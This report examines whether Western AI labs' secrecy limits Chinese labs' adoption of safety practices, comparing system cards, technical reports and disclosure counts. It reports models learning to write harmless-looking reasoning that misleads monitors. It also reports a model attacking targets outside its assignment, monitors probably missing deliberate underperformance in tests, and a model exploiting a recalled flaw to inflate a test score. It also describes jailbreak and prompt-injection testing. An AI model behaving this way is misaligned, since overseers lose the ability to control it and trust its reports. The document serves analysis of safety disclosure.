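# Secrecy at Western frontier AI labs and the spread of safety practice to China

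## What would it mean for secrecy to limit the spread of safety practice?

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. The leading American ones are OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, maker of Claude; and Google DeepMind, the Google division behind Gemini. They keep most of their training methods and parts of their safeguards private. In China, DeepSeek, the Qwen team at Alibaba and Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models, publish detailed technical reports and release many of their models for anyone to download. If Western labs learn how to keep powerful models from causing harm and do not explain how, Chinese labs may have to do without those methods. This could affect people all over the world, because Chinese models are used far beyond China.

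In early 2025, the Hangzhou startup DeepSeek released its R1 model, which alarmed investors and led to the chipmaker Nvidia suffering the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that many Chinese labs started by building on Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for download, and soon stopped needing it. Published work from the United States has therefore helped Chinese developers before, at least with making models capable. The Chinese field also extends beyond the three best-known labs. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, a newsletter by Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, also follows MiniMax, Z.ai (which makes the GLM models) and the electronics company Xiaomi.

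### What labs do to prevent harm

Safety practice covers everything a lab does to prevent harm from its models: training, safeguards, monitoring, testing and the rules that govern them.

Safety training changes the model itself. Developers have people rate the model's answers, then adjust the model towards the highly rated ones. They also attack the model and train it to withstand the attacks. Deliberately trying to break a system's safeguards to find their weaknesses is called red-teaming. Many of these attacks are jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain, such as chemical weapons, so an attacker does not need a new one for each question.

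A classifier safeguard is a separate model, or a detector attached to the main model, that flags or blocks harmful exchanges. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, rates such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Anthropic's version, the constitutional classifier, is trained on examples that a model generates from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. A linear probe is a detector that needs much less computing power. It multiplies each of the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total suggests a harmful exchange.

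Internal monitoring is a lab's automated and human review of what its own models do during training, testing and use by staff. Reviewers often read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, for signs that the model is misleading them or planning something it should not do. Developers can easily undermine this method by training a model to write harmless-looking reasoning. Bengio and colleagues warn that the model can learn to mislead instead, which makes monitoring much less useful. A lab copying the method would need to know about this risk too.

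Two further practices are more about decisions than software. In dangerous-capability tests, a lab measures whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or could itself escape human control. A company safety framework sets out what the company will do if a model reaches a given threshold, such as adding safeguards before release. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

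### Technical reports, system cards and open weights

Labs tell the public about their models in several ways, each of which gives readers different information. A technical report describes a model's architecture, training data, training steps and performance. An engineer could learn a great deal from it about training a model but almost nothing about guarding one. A system card describes the model's capabilities, its risks and the safety tests that the lab ran; some companies publish much the same information in a "model card". A system card might report that a safeguard blocked nearly every attack without giving enough detail for anyone to build the safeguard.

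An open-weight model has parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. The weights don't fully show how the developer made the model, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers who release weights usually keep the training code and data. People who download the weights get the results of the safety training and can test them, but have to guess at the procedure. They also don't get any classifier that the developer runs on its own servers, or any system for monitoring its staff's use of the model, unless the developer releases it separately.

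Open weights therefore do not show how open a lab is about safety. In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates openness about safety techniques from openness about source code, science, data, capabilities or goals. He considers openness about safety measures plausibly good for both present and future generations, and is less certain about some of the other kinds. An essay from the Future of Life Institute likewise rejects a single scale from secret to open, and distinguishes technical information, such as papers and code, from strategic information, such as a company's goals and forecasts.

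### How much of a method is public

Even for a single safety method, "published" can mean very different things. A laser from the 1960s illustrates this. Many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure, but none had got past about half an atmosphere, because at higher pressure the electric current jumped through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory had solved the problem by early 1968. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), a study of how the technique spread, reports that the device stayed classified for two years before the laboratory announced it in 1970 as the TEA laser.

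After that, another laboratory could have learned about the laser at any of five levels of disclosure. The same levels apply to a classifier safeguard.

| Level of disclosure | TEA laser | Classifier safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| That it exists | A gas laser works at atmospheric pressure | The lab runs a classifier on its model |
| Its principle | Pulses too short for an arc to form, fired across the laser's axis | A second model learns from written rules what to block |
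| Its design | The "pin-bar" arrangement of the electrodes | What text the classifier receives, when it runs, and what happens when it flags something |
| Its full recipe | Every dimension, part and step of assembly | The rules, prompts, data, training settings and thresholds |
| The working artefact | A finished laser from one of the firms that sold them | The code, training data and weights |

The lowest level, knowing only that something works, is more useful than it seems. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) quotes a physicist on another type of laser, the helium–neon laser, which takes so much patience to align that nobody would believe in it without knowing it could work. People who know a result is real keep trying for longer. An announcement that a safeguard works may therefore help a competitor even if it contains no technical detail.

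Even a full written recipe can fall short. Anybody who had already built a pin-bar laser could build another in a few days, yet no scientist got a TEA laser to work from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had gained essential tacit knowledge from personal contact. Tacit knowledge is know-how learned by doing, which written descriptions do not fully convey. Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists this way. Only one involves anything hidden, namely the tricks of the trade that an expert prefers to keep or that a journal has no room to print. The other four fail to spread even when everyone is open. The expert may not realise that a visitor needs to be told something, or may do an important step out of habit without noticing it. Some things an expert can only point to or demonstrate, and some abilities, like speaking a native language, are learned without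 knowing how one does them.

If a Chinese lab reads a complete paper on a safeguard and still cannot get it to work, the cause may be missing experience rather than secrecy, in which case more publication would help only a little. The laser comparison has limits, because software can be copied exactly and a laser cannot. A lab that releases working code, and not just a paper, saves others from having to learn much of the craft, as a ready-made laser did.

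### Secrecy about methods and secrecy about results

A lab can disclose how a method works without disclosing whether it applied the method to a particular model or how well it worked there, and vice versa. For example, researchers have published safety training methods in which AI systems help people judge answers that are hard to check, but Bengio and colleagues write that how far developers use these methods on today's most advanced models "is not publicly known". Company frameworks raise the same difficulty. *Second key update*, by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that anyone can read the commitments but outsiders struggle to confirm that a company keeps them.

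When the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed what Chinese developers disclose about safety, it counted only specific results for a named model, such as a score for resistance to jailbreaks. It ignored general claims that a developer had trained or tested a model for safety, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and attack tests, as the Arabic-language news site Arab48 reports in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). The document describes a policy but does not let a reader check how any one model did. SemiAnalysis also cautioned that a missing result does not prove that the developer ran no test.

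Secrecy about methods limits the spread of safety practice more directly than secrecy about results, because a lab can't copy a design it hasn't seen. Secrecy about results works more slowly, by weakening the case for adopting a method. An engineer who wants to add a classifier must persuade managers to pay for it, which is harder without figures on how many attacks it stops and how many harmless requests it blocks by mistake. Silence about results also makes the spread harder to observe. If a Chinese lab adopts a Western method without telling anyone, outsiders can't distinguish it from a lab that hasn't adopted the method.

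### A test with four conditions

To say that secrecy limits the spread of safety practice is to make a claim about cause. It means that if a Western lab had published a certain method, a Chinese lab would now be doing something different. For that to be true of any given method and lab, four conditions must all hold:

1. Withholding: the Western lab keeps the method, or an essential part of it, from the public.
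2. Unavailability: the Chinese lab cannot get the method some other way, or reinvent it, in useful time.
3. Willingness: the Chinese lab would use the method if it had it.
4. Effect: using the method would change the lab's safety practice.

Each condition can sound likely while the whole claim remains doubtful. If each has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, and the answer may well differ between classifiers and internal monitoring, or between DeepSeek and Alibaba. Secrecy might also limit a safeguard's spread only partly, by delaying it a year or making it more expensive without keeping it out of China for good.

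Secrecy does not limit the spread of a safety method if public documents already contain enough detail to rebuild it. A paper that gives only the principle does not show that they do. Good evidence would be a team with no ties to the original lab getting similar performance by working from public documents. If such a team fails, the lab may have withheld a detail, which would count as secrecy, or the team may have lacked tacit knowledge, which would not.

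Unavailability depends on how far others would have obtained the same knowledge without publication, which *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on whether publishing AI research reduces its misuse, calls "counterfactual possession". This depends partly on whether they employ people able to do the research themselves. Labs that can train a model near the frontier employ very skilled engineers, who may be able to work out a safeguard on their own. They might also hear about it from a new colleague. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, might pass on some of a model's trained caution without any written description. Dated evidence that a Chinese lab had an equivalent method soon after the Western lab would show that this condition was not met. The evidence suggests that it was met for the TEA laser, since nobody else had matched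 the Canadian device when the laboratory announced it two years after building it.

"Useful time" depends on how the model is deployed. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add a classifier months after launch, but one that releases the weights cannot recall them, so any protection that has to be in the weights must be ready before release.

Chinese labs' willingness to adopt safety methods is easiest to judge from methods that are not secret. If they quickly adopt methods that Western labs publish in full, they would probably adopt others too. If they leave published methods unused for years, something other than secrecy is holding them back, such as cost, competition, different priorities or the lack of any legal duty. Bengio and colleagues note that the existence of an effective safeguard does not ensure safety, because developers differ in what they adopt and how they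 apply it. Evidence of adoption could mislead, though, because a lab that uses a method without announcing it would look unwilling.

The effect condition can fail even when a lab installs the method. The lab may already have something just as good, or the method may not suit the way the lab releases its models. People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards fairly easily, and the developer has little means of seeing what they do with it. A classifier on DeepSeek's servers could protect DeepSeek's own chatbot, but not copies of the model on other people's machines. The most direct evidence of such a failure would be tests showing that the lab's models gave harmful help as often after adoption as before, or signs that most of the risk came from downloaded copies that the safeguard did not cover.

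## What do US labs withhold about safety, and why?

US labs' system cards and model cards can describe dozens of safety tests, but they contain much less about how the lab got the model to behave well, which is what another developer would need.

### How training details disappeared

Labs used to publish nearly everything about how they built language models, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner recalls in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. OpenAI broke with this habit in March 2023, when it left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of the model's technical report, citing competition and safety. By 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote, the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances.

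Safety reporting has been less consistent. OpenAI released a system card for GPT-4 that described the model's risks but not how OpenAI made it. In 2025 the company issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", Fortune reported. Around the same time, an AI governance expert criticised Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro as meagre, and a Google spokesperson replied that the company would release a fuller safety report once per model family. EU rules have since brought back a little information about training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for example, is a form about the data behind Claude Opus 5 that the company completed for the European market.

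### What the 2026 cards disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI describes where the training data came from in one sentence, stating that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information.

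It gives a little more detail about safety training. OpenAI trained Astra on a large set of examples applying the Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave. It also trained Astra to resist prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or email to hijack an AI agent. The passage includes none of the training examples.

OpenAI gives far more detail about its results than about its method. On a set of 1,810 prompt injections from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. A competent team could start building something similar from that description alone, but it would have to work out for itself how to reward the attacker and how to keep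 the model useful.

The table places five kinds of information about Astra on the levels of disclosure from the previous section.

| Subject | What OpenAI discloses about Astra | Level of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training data | The kinds of lesson, and the use of automated attackers to write some of the material | Principle |
| Reward design | Training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, with no significant direct grading of the chain of thought | Principle |
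| Safeguard thresholds | The capability levels that call for stronger safeguards, and the test scores that point to each level | Design, with further details in an internal report |
| Raw reasoning | Short excerpts for readers, and fuller access for some outside testers | Samples of the working artefact |
| Test details | Question counts, scoring, expert scores and results, but not every question or scenario | Between design and full recipe, depending on the test |

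OpenAI is quite open about capability thresholds. On a 322-question virology test, it set the threshold at 31 per cent, roughly the score that only the top fifth of human experts reach, and Astra scored 55.78 per cent. A lab copying a safeguard would also need operating thresholds, such as how suspicious a message must look before a classifier blocks it. These are harder to publish safely, and OpenAI keeps an internal Safeguards Report for details it considers unsuitable for the public.

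Outsiders get less access to models' raw reasoning. OpenAI's programming interface provides summaries of Astra's chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. AISI warned that such gaps could undermine monitoring that relies on the summaries. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a version with visible reasoning for two of its three days of testing.

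Anthropic is similarly brief about data, describing a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic data in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two products share weights, but Mythos 5 goes only to vetted partners who defend critical software, while Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where its classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as the weaker Opus 4.8 where they do. A competitor can infer that a very capable model behind a classifier works well enough to sell, but not how to build the classifier.

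Anthropic names two methods it used to clean the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, deduplication and classification, which reveals little beyond the existence of a filter. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes that model's weaker cyber and biology skills partly to Anthropic "avoiding relevant training". Other labs could follow that principle, but they would still have to decide which training counts as relevant. Anthropic has also withheld results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complained that the company had several times mentioned running an informative test without giving the outcome.

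Any lab can adopt some safety practices after reading a one-sentence description. For example, Anthropic confirmed in the card for Opus 4.5 that it does not train on the model's chain of thought, a precaution that keeps a model from learning to write harmless-looking reasoning. But following this rule may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra could follow instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time in medium-length passages, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is still looking for the cause, so it doesn't yet have an explanation to share with other labs.

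Google DeepMind spreads its disclosures over several documents. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes model cards as a source of "essential information", but the company directs readers to separate safety reports for its full evaluation results and its plans for reducing risk. The safety report for Gemini 3 Pro explains the general approach to threat modelling. Google DeepMind identified dangerous scenarios using public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement, and it says its estimates of harm are highly uncertain. The company discloses less about smaller releases. In *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, it says it has "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety" without describing the changes, and it refers readers to the previous model's card for more about known limitations.

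### Competition

All three companies make money from their models, so they have an obvious reason to keep useful techniques from competitors. Toner (2026), who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that an insight about designing or training models often fits into a few sentences, perhaps one. A lab could therefore give away months of work by publishing a detail that looks ordinary.

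Toner also argued that disclosing most of what the public needs to know would not hurt companies' competitiveness if they did it appropriately. Her examples include the results of risk tests, the goals a company trains its models to pursue, its reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient, and data on how much AI already automates AI research. This information overlaps very little with trade secrets.

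This is a strong argument for publishing results but a weaker one for publishing methods, because Toner counts training recipes among the sensitive secrets, and much of safety training is part of the recipe. Training on human ratings, for instance, began as a way to make models behave as people want and then made chatbots good enough to sell. A classifier that runs outside the model is easier to separate from the commercial product.

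Toner's proposals would not necessarily help Chinese labs. She suggests that companies could give sensitive information to the US government, or to an independent auditor under a non-disclosure agreement, instead of publishing it. Both routes could make American labs more accountable without giving engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot any new information.

### Attackers and dangerous knowledge

OpenAI says it keeps its full Safeguards Report internal because some of the details could help attackers. This is reasonable for exact thresholds, the precise wording of a classifier's rules, or a list of jailbreaks that still work. Someone who knows exactly what a filter blocks can reword a request just enough to get past it.

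Fear of attackers explains why a lab might publish the design of a safeguard and keep its settings secret, but not why it would withhold the design too. Security engineers generally distrust defences that fail as soon as an outsider learns how they are designed. In a post on preparing Astra for release, OpenAI lists trained refusals, safety classifiers and later detection of misuse as layers of its cyber safeguards. It also mentions that it added activation classifiers, a category that includes linear probes, with GPT-5.6. Anthropic has gone further and published papers on its classifiers.

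Some safety tests contain dangerous material. OpenAI wrote three detailed biological attack scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, to check whether its safeguards would interrupt the plan. It shows them only to selected outside experts because publishing them might help a real attacker. In cybersecurity tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and an operating system. OpenAI is withholding the product names and how the attacks work while some systems may remain unpatched. It could release those details once the software makers have fixed the flaws, but the biological attack plans would still be dangerous.

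Labs also hide test questions because a model that has seen them in training may score well without having the skill. In one public cyber test, OpenAI gave Astra a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra failed to exploit it, but recalled a different flaw from public records and used that one to take control. Astra got a perfect score on the test, though OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. A Chinese lab would have to write its own questions for a comparable test, but it could copy the design because OpenAI describes how it chose and scored the tasks.

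### Legal worries and staff time

Competition law discourages American labs from sharing safety information even with each other. Companies already exchange some warnings about threats under a 2015 law on cybersecurity information, but Toner reported hearing in private conversations that their lawyers advise them to limit this, for fear of antitrust liability. She wants the Department of Justice to clarify what they may do. Antitrust worries can explain why labs share little privately, but they explain less well why labs leave papers unpublished, since a published paper would be open to every competitor equally. A lab might also worry that a frank account of how its safeguards failed would help someone suing it. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because a company has little reason to admit it.

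Lack of time is probably another important reason. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its safety documents, has seven entries for Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite models dated between February and early September 2026, about one a month. Referring readers to the previous card saves work when two models are similar. Explaining a safeguard well enough for outsiders to rebuild it takes much longer than reporting a score, because it means spelling out steps that everyone on the team already knows. Researchers at Anthropic have said that they are generally free to publish, but that they weigh how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

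### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, gives labs much more reason to hide what their models write than how their safeguards work. Labs routinely distil their own models, and Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger ones this way. US labs object to Chinese companies distilling American models, which violates the terms of service.

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusation of distillation. According to Toner's summary, the company found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude that it judged to be distillation attempts. Toner thinks the evidence for the practice is strong but that it is unclear how much the practice matters. Distillation supplies training data but can't copy a whole model, and she doubts it is the main reason Chinese labs have kept up.

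In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect Chinese distillation attempts, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). Chinese state media called the report evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress". On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities", according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Beijing rejected the claims, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. The Trivium China Podcast, made by a consultancy on Chinese policy, describes a newer Chinese argument that banning distillation is an unfair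 trading practice.

The Chinese and US governments are partly arguing about different things. China is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, but the US objects to unauthorised access to restricted models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute made this distinction in The Korea Times, and added that the allegations are still contested.

The risk of distillation helps explain why labs might show customers summaries instead of raw reasoning. A full chain of thought shows each step towards an answer, which makes it better training material than the answer alone. But distillation can't justify withholding a paper about a classifier, because the paper doesn't reveal any more of the main model's output to copy. Distillation does make cooperation with Chinese labs more awkward. Anthropic has publicly accused companies including DeepSeek and Moonshot of it, and a US lab would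 find it hard to explain to Congress why it was helping them, even with safety.

### Safety hoarding

Labs can state most of these reasons openly, but some critics also suspect them of "safety hoarding", which means withholding important safety research for commercial gain, perhaps to look safer than competitors or to keep regulators from noticing a problem. One of these critics, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that hoarding leads safety teams at different labs to repeat each other's work and lets other developers build more capable models without the best available protections.

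Some evidence suggests that labs restrict publication. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look less capable or less safe than other models. A few months later Calvin French-Owen, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that much of its safety work was unpublished. A 2025 study found similar secrecy among self-driving car companies, which withheld crash data partly because they saw knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage.

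The researcher who made the argument was confident that labs keep some safety research to themselves but much less sure why, and thought that benign explanations might well be enough. Most of this research probably goes unpublished for lack of time or because it offers only small improvements.

One objection is that hoarding safety methods would often bring little profit. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, but they have less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower risk of global catastrophe, since everyone else would share the benefit. Labs are therefore most likely to hoard methods that also improve the product, such as one that stops an AI agent from using a company's computers without permission. That saves the customer money and may also prevent much worse harm.

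Labs also publish results that embarrass them. OpenAI published AISI's finding that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 simulated tests when the instructions didn't mention internet access. It also admitted that its monitors probably wouldn't reliably catch Astra deliberately doing badly in tests. These disclosures are evidence against the idea that labs hide whatever looks bad. They are weaker evidence against the idea that labs withhold methods to stay ahead of competitors, because a bad result gives competitors no technique to copy. A lab's motive for withholding methods makes no immediate difference to a Chinese engineer, but it affects what would help. Paying people to write up their methods would solve a shortage of time, but it wouldn't stop labs from withholding methods for competitive reasons.

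### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Some people think American labs are not secretive enough. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that they should do far more to protect their model weights and their "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs needed to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human experts across most fields). He estimates that stealing these secrets would help China as much as having at least ten times the computing power. His remedies include strict staff vetting, secure research rooms, and limits on who may know what, since perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need to know how a given breakthrough works.

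Safety is a large part of his reasoning. He thinks that if the United States is one or two years ahead when AI becomes extremely powerful, it can slow down and check that its systems are safe. With a lead of one or two months, he expects a race in which neither country dares to stop. He also fears that the Chinese government might skip safety precautions to win. If he is right, publishing a training breakthrough could make everyone less safe, including people in China.

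Aschenbrenner's argument does not require secrecy about safety methods as such. A classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons does not bring anyone closer to general intelligence, so sharing it would do little to reduce the United States' lead. Sharing it might even serve his purpose, since a Chinese lab that already had good safeguards would have less reason to skip them when rushing. The difficult cases are training methods that make a model both safer and more capable, which his argument does cover. His security measures would probably also lead researchers to publish less about everything, including safety, because they would work in secure rooms and need clearance for every paper.

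Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on a lead that has since shrunk. He expected a few American labs to be far ahead if they kept their secrets, but in 2026 Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University described the gap to The Korea Times as "narrow and fragile". Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for model intelligence in July, though it had fallen to ninth by September. Aschenbrenner could answer that the lead shrank because labs let their secrets leak. Toner thinks theft and distillation have helped Chinese labs, but that Chinese researchers are also innovative. If she is right, tighter security would restore only part of the lead. With a smaller lead, secrecy gives American labs less time for safety work, and it matters more whether Chinese labs have good safeguards of their own.

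## Are DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi more open about safety?

DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot publish far more than the leading American labs about how to build a capable model, but usually less about how they keep it from doing harm.

### What DeepSeek discloses about V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two models that anyone can download. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model: much of it consists of small networks called experts, only a few of which process each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning trails the best models by about three to six months.

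DeepSeek describes the engineering in great detail. V4-Pro has 61 layers, and most of its experts are in groups of 384, with six in each group processing any given token. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 94.4 million. It also gives the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, and says when it raised and lowered that rate. Finding good values for these settings takes expensive experiments, so another lab can save money by starting from DeepSeek's.

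DeepSeek also explains what went wrong during training. The model's error sometimes jumped suddenly, and the team traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers. It fixed them by choosing the experts for each token using a slightly older copy of the model's weights, and by capping certain values inside the network at 10. DeepSeek says that it does not fully understand why either fix works and that it is sharing them so that others can investigate. It credits the capping technique to a 2025 publication by OpenAI, so at least one published American method is used in a Chinese frontier model.

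The previous section sorted OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-6 Astra by level. The same exercise for V4 gives almost the opposite pattern.

| Subject | What DeepSeek discloses about V4 | Level of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layer counts, dimensions and formulas, plus the weights | Full recipe and working artefact |
| Training settings | Batch sizes, learning rates, stages and fixes for instability | Close to full recipe |
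| Training data | The total amount and the broad kinds of text | Principle |
| Training after the main run | The steps and formulas, but not the data | Design |
| Safety training | No description | None |
| Safety tests | No results | None |

The table of contents in DeepSeek's V4 paper lists no section on safety. DeepSeek tested V4 on knowledge, reasoning, programming, long documents and agent tasks, and had people compare its Chinese writing and office work with that of American models. It reports no test of whether V4 refuses dangerous requests or resists jailbreaks. DeepSeek filtered out machine-generated and templated text, which can make a model worse, from its web data, but mentions no filter for dangerous material.

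The training that follows the main run would be the natural place for safety. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. It then trains a single student model to imitate them all, by minimising this sum:

loss = w₁ × D₁ + w₂ × D₂ + … + wₙ × Dₙ

Each D measures how far the student's predictions differ from those of one specialist, and each w is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist. A specialist in refusing dangerous requests would fit into this formula as easily as one in mathematics, but DeepSeek does not mention a refusal specialist.

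DeepSeek has published the design of a system that could support internal safety monitoring, although it built the system for other reasons. The company trains its agents in isolated computing environments called sandboxes and runs hundreds of thousands of these at once. For each sandbox, it keeps an ordered log of every command the agent gave and its result. DeepSeek uses the logs to resume interrupted jobs, trace the cause of each change and replay past sessions exactly. Someone checking whether an agent had tried to escape its sandbox would need the same record, but DeepSeek has not disclosed whether anyone reads the logs for signs of misbehaviour.

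V4 can also classify messages with little extra computation. Chatbots often use a small separate model for tasks such as deciding whether a question needs a web search. DeepSeek instead adds a special marker to the user's message, and V4 classifies the message by reusing computation it has already done. The published list of classifications includes the message's subject and whether it needs a search, but not whether it is harmful. A lab could add harmfulness to the list to get a basic classifier safeguard, though a jailbreak that works on the main model might work on the classifier too.

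### Kimi and Qwen

Moonshot follows a similar pattern. Its Kimi Team opened the 2025 report *Kimi K2* with a new algorithm for updating the model's weights, which let the company train on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error. Moonshot announced K3 in *Kimi K3* (2026) and promised to release its weights by 27 July, along with a technical report on its architecture, training and evaluations. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot called it the first open model of that size.

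Moonshot released both, along with some of the software it uses to run the model. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists fast code for the model's attention calculations, a library that passes data between experts, and tools for running agents at scale. This gives other developers some of Moonshot's efficiency methods as working code, the easiest form for them to use.

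Alibaba's Qwen team publishes separate reports on different branches of its model family, such as the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It has also released Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that anyone can download, but a reader who looked only at the reports on Alibaba's main models would miss it. Judging a lab's openness about safety therefore means looking at everything it publishes, which is harder than checking whether each model has a system card.

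### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

DeepSeek has published detailed safety results at least once. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1, eight months after the model's release. In the paper's supplementary material, DeepSeek reported how R1 did on public safety tests, on the company's own test questions, in many languages and against jailbreaks. It gave results for R1 alone and with the external "risk control system" that DeepSeek uses in its own services.

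The system first compares the user's message with a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with written instructions for judging whether the exchange is unsafe. The system can then withdraw R1's answer. DeepSeek printed the instructions for V3 in the supplement. Another lab would have to write its own keyword list, but it could build the rest in a few days, since V3's weights are public too. DeepSeek has disclosed more about this system than OpenAI has about the classifiers around Astra.

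DeepSeek concluded that R1 alone was moderately safe, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and much safer with the risk control system. Its main weakness was jailbreaks. *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, an article in the China Media Project's Lingua Sinica, notes that by DeepSeek's own figures, jailbreaks succeeded up to three times as often on its model as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

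The China Media Project also doubted that the system solved the problem, because its staff still got instructions for making weapons and drugs from R1 on DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably running. These informal trials do not show how often the system fails. But the design has an obvious weakness, because a request that avoids the listed keywords may never reach V3. The results for the model alone matter most for people who run R1 on their own computers without such a system.

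Peer review probably explains much of this openness. *Nature*'s news team reported that DeepSeek had added details about R1's training data and safety in response to reviewers' comments. The V4 report, which DeepSeek released itself, has no equivalent section. DeepSeek evidently can test a model for safety and write up the results, but without reviewers asking for them, it had less reason to include them in the V4 report.

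### Thirty-one safety results in 857 releases

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis published the broadest count so far. According to The Indian Express, it reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of the models, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine models, or 1.1 per cent, had a result available at or before launch. Publishing results by launch matters most for open-weight models because developers cannot recall them. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis counted.

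According to Arab48, SemiAnalysis classed 741 of the releases as products and 116 as research models. Its researchers searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for specific results on harmful or toxic answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. This definition is generous in that a single privacy score counts as much as a full set of tests on biological weapons.

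It is also strict in that SemiAnalysis did not extend a result for one model to other sizes or versions of it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving AI-written code, lists ten Qwen3.5 models from February and March 2026 alone, ranging from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters. If Alibaba had carefully tested the largest and published the results, the other nine would still have counted as having none. A company that releases many small variants will therefore look worse than one that releases a single large model. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies, because companies name and divide their releases differently.

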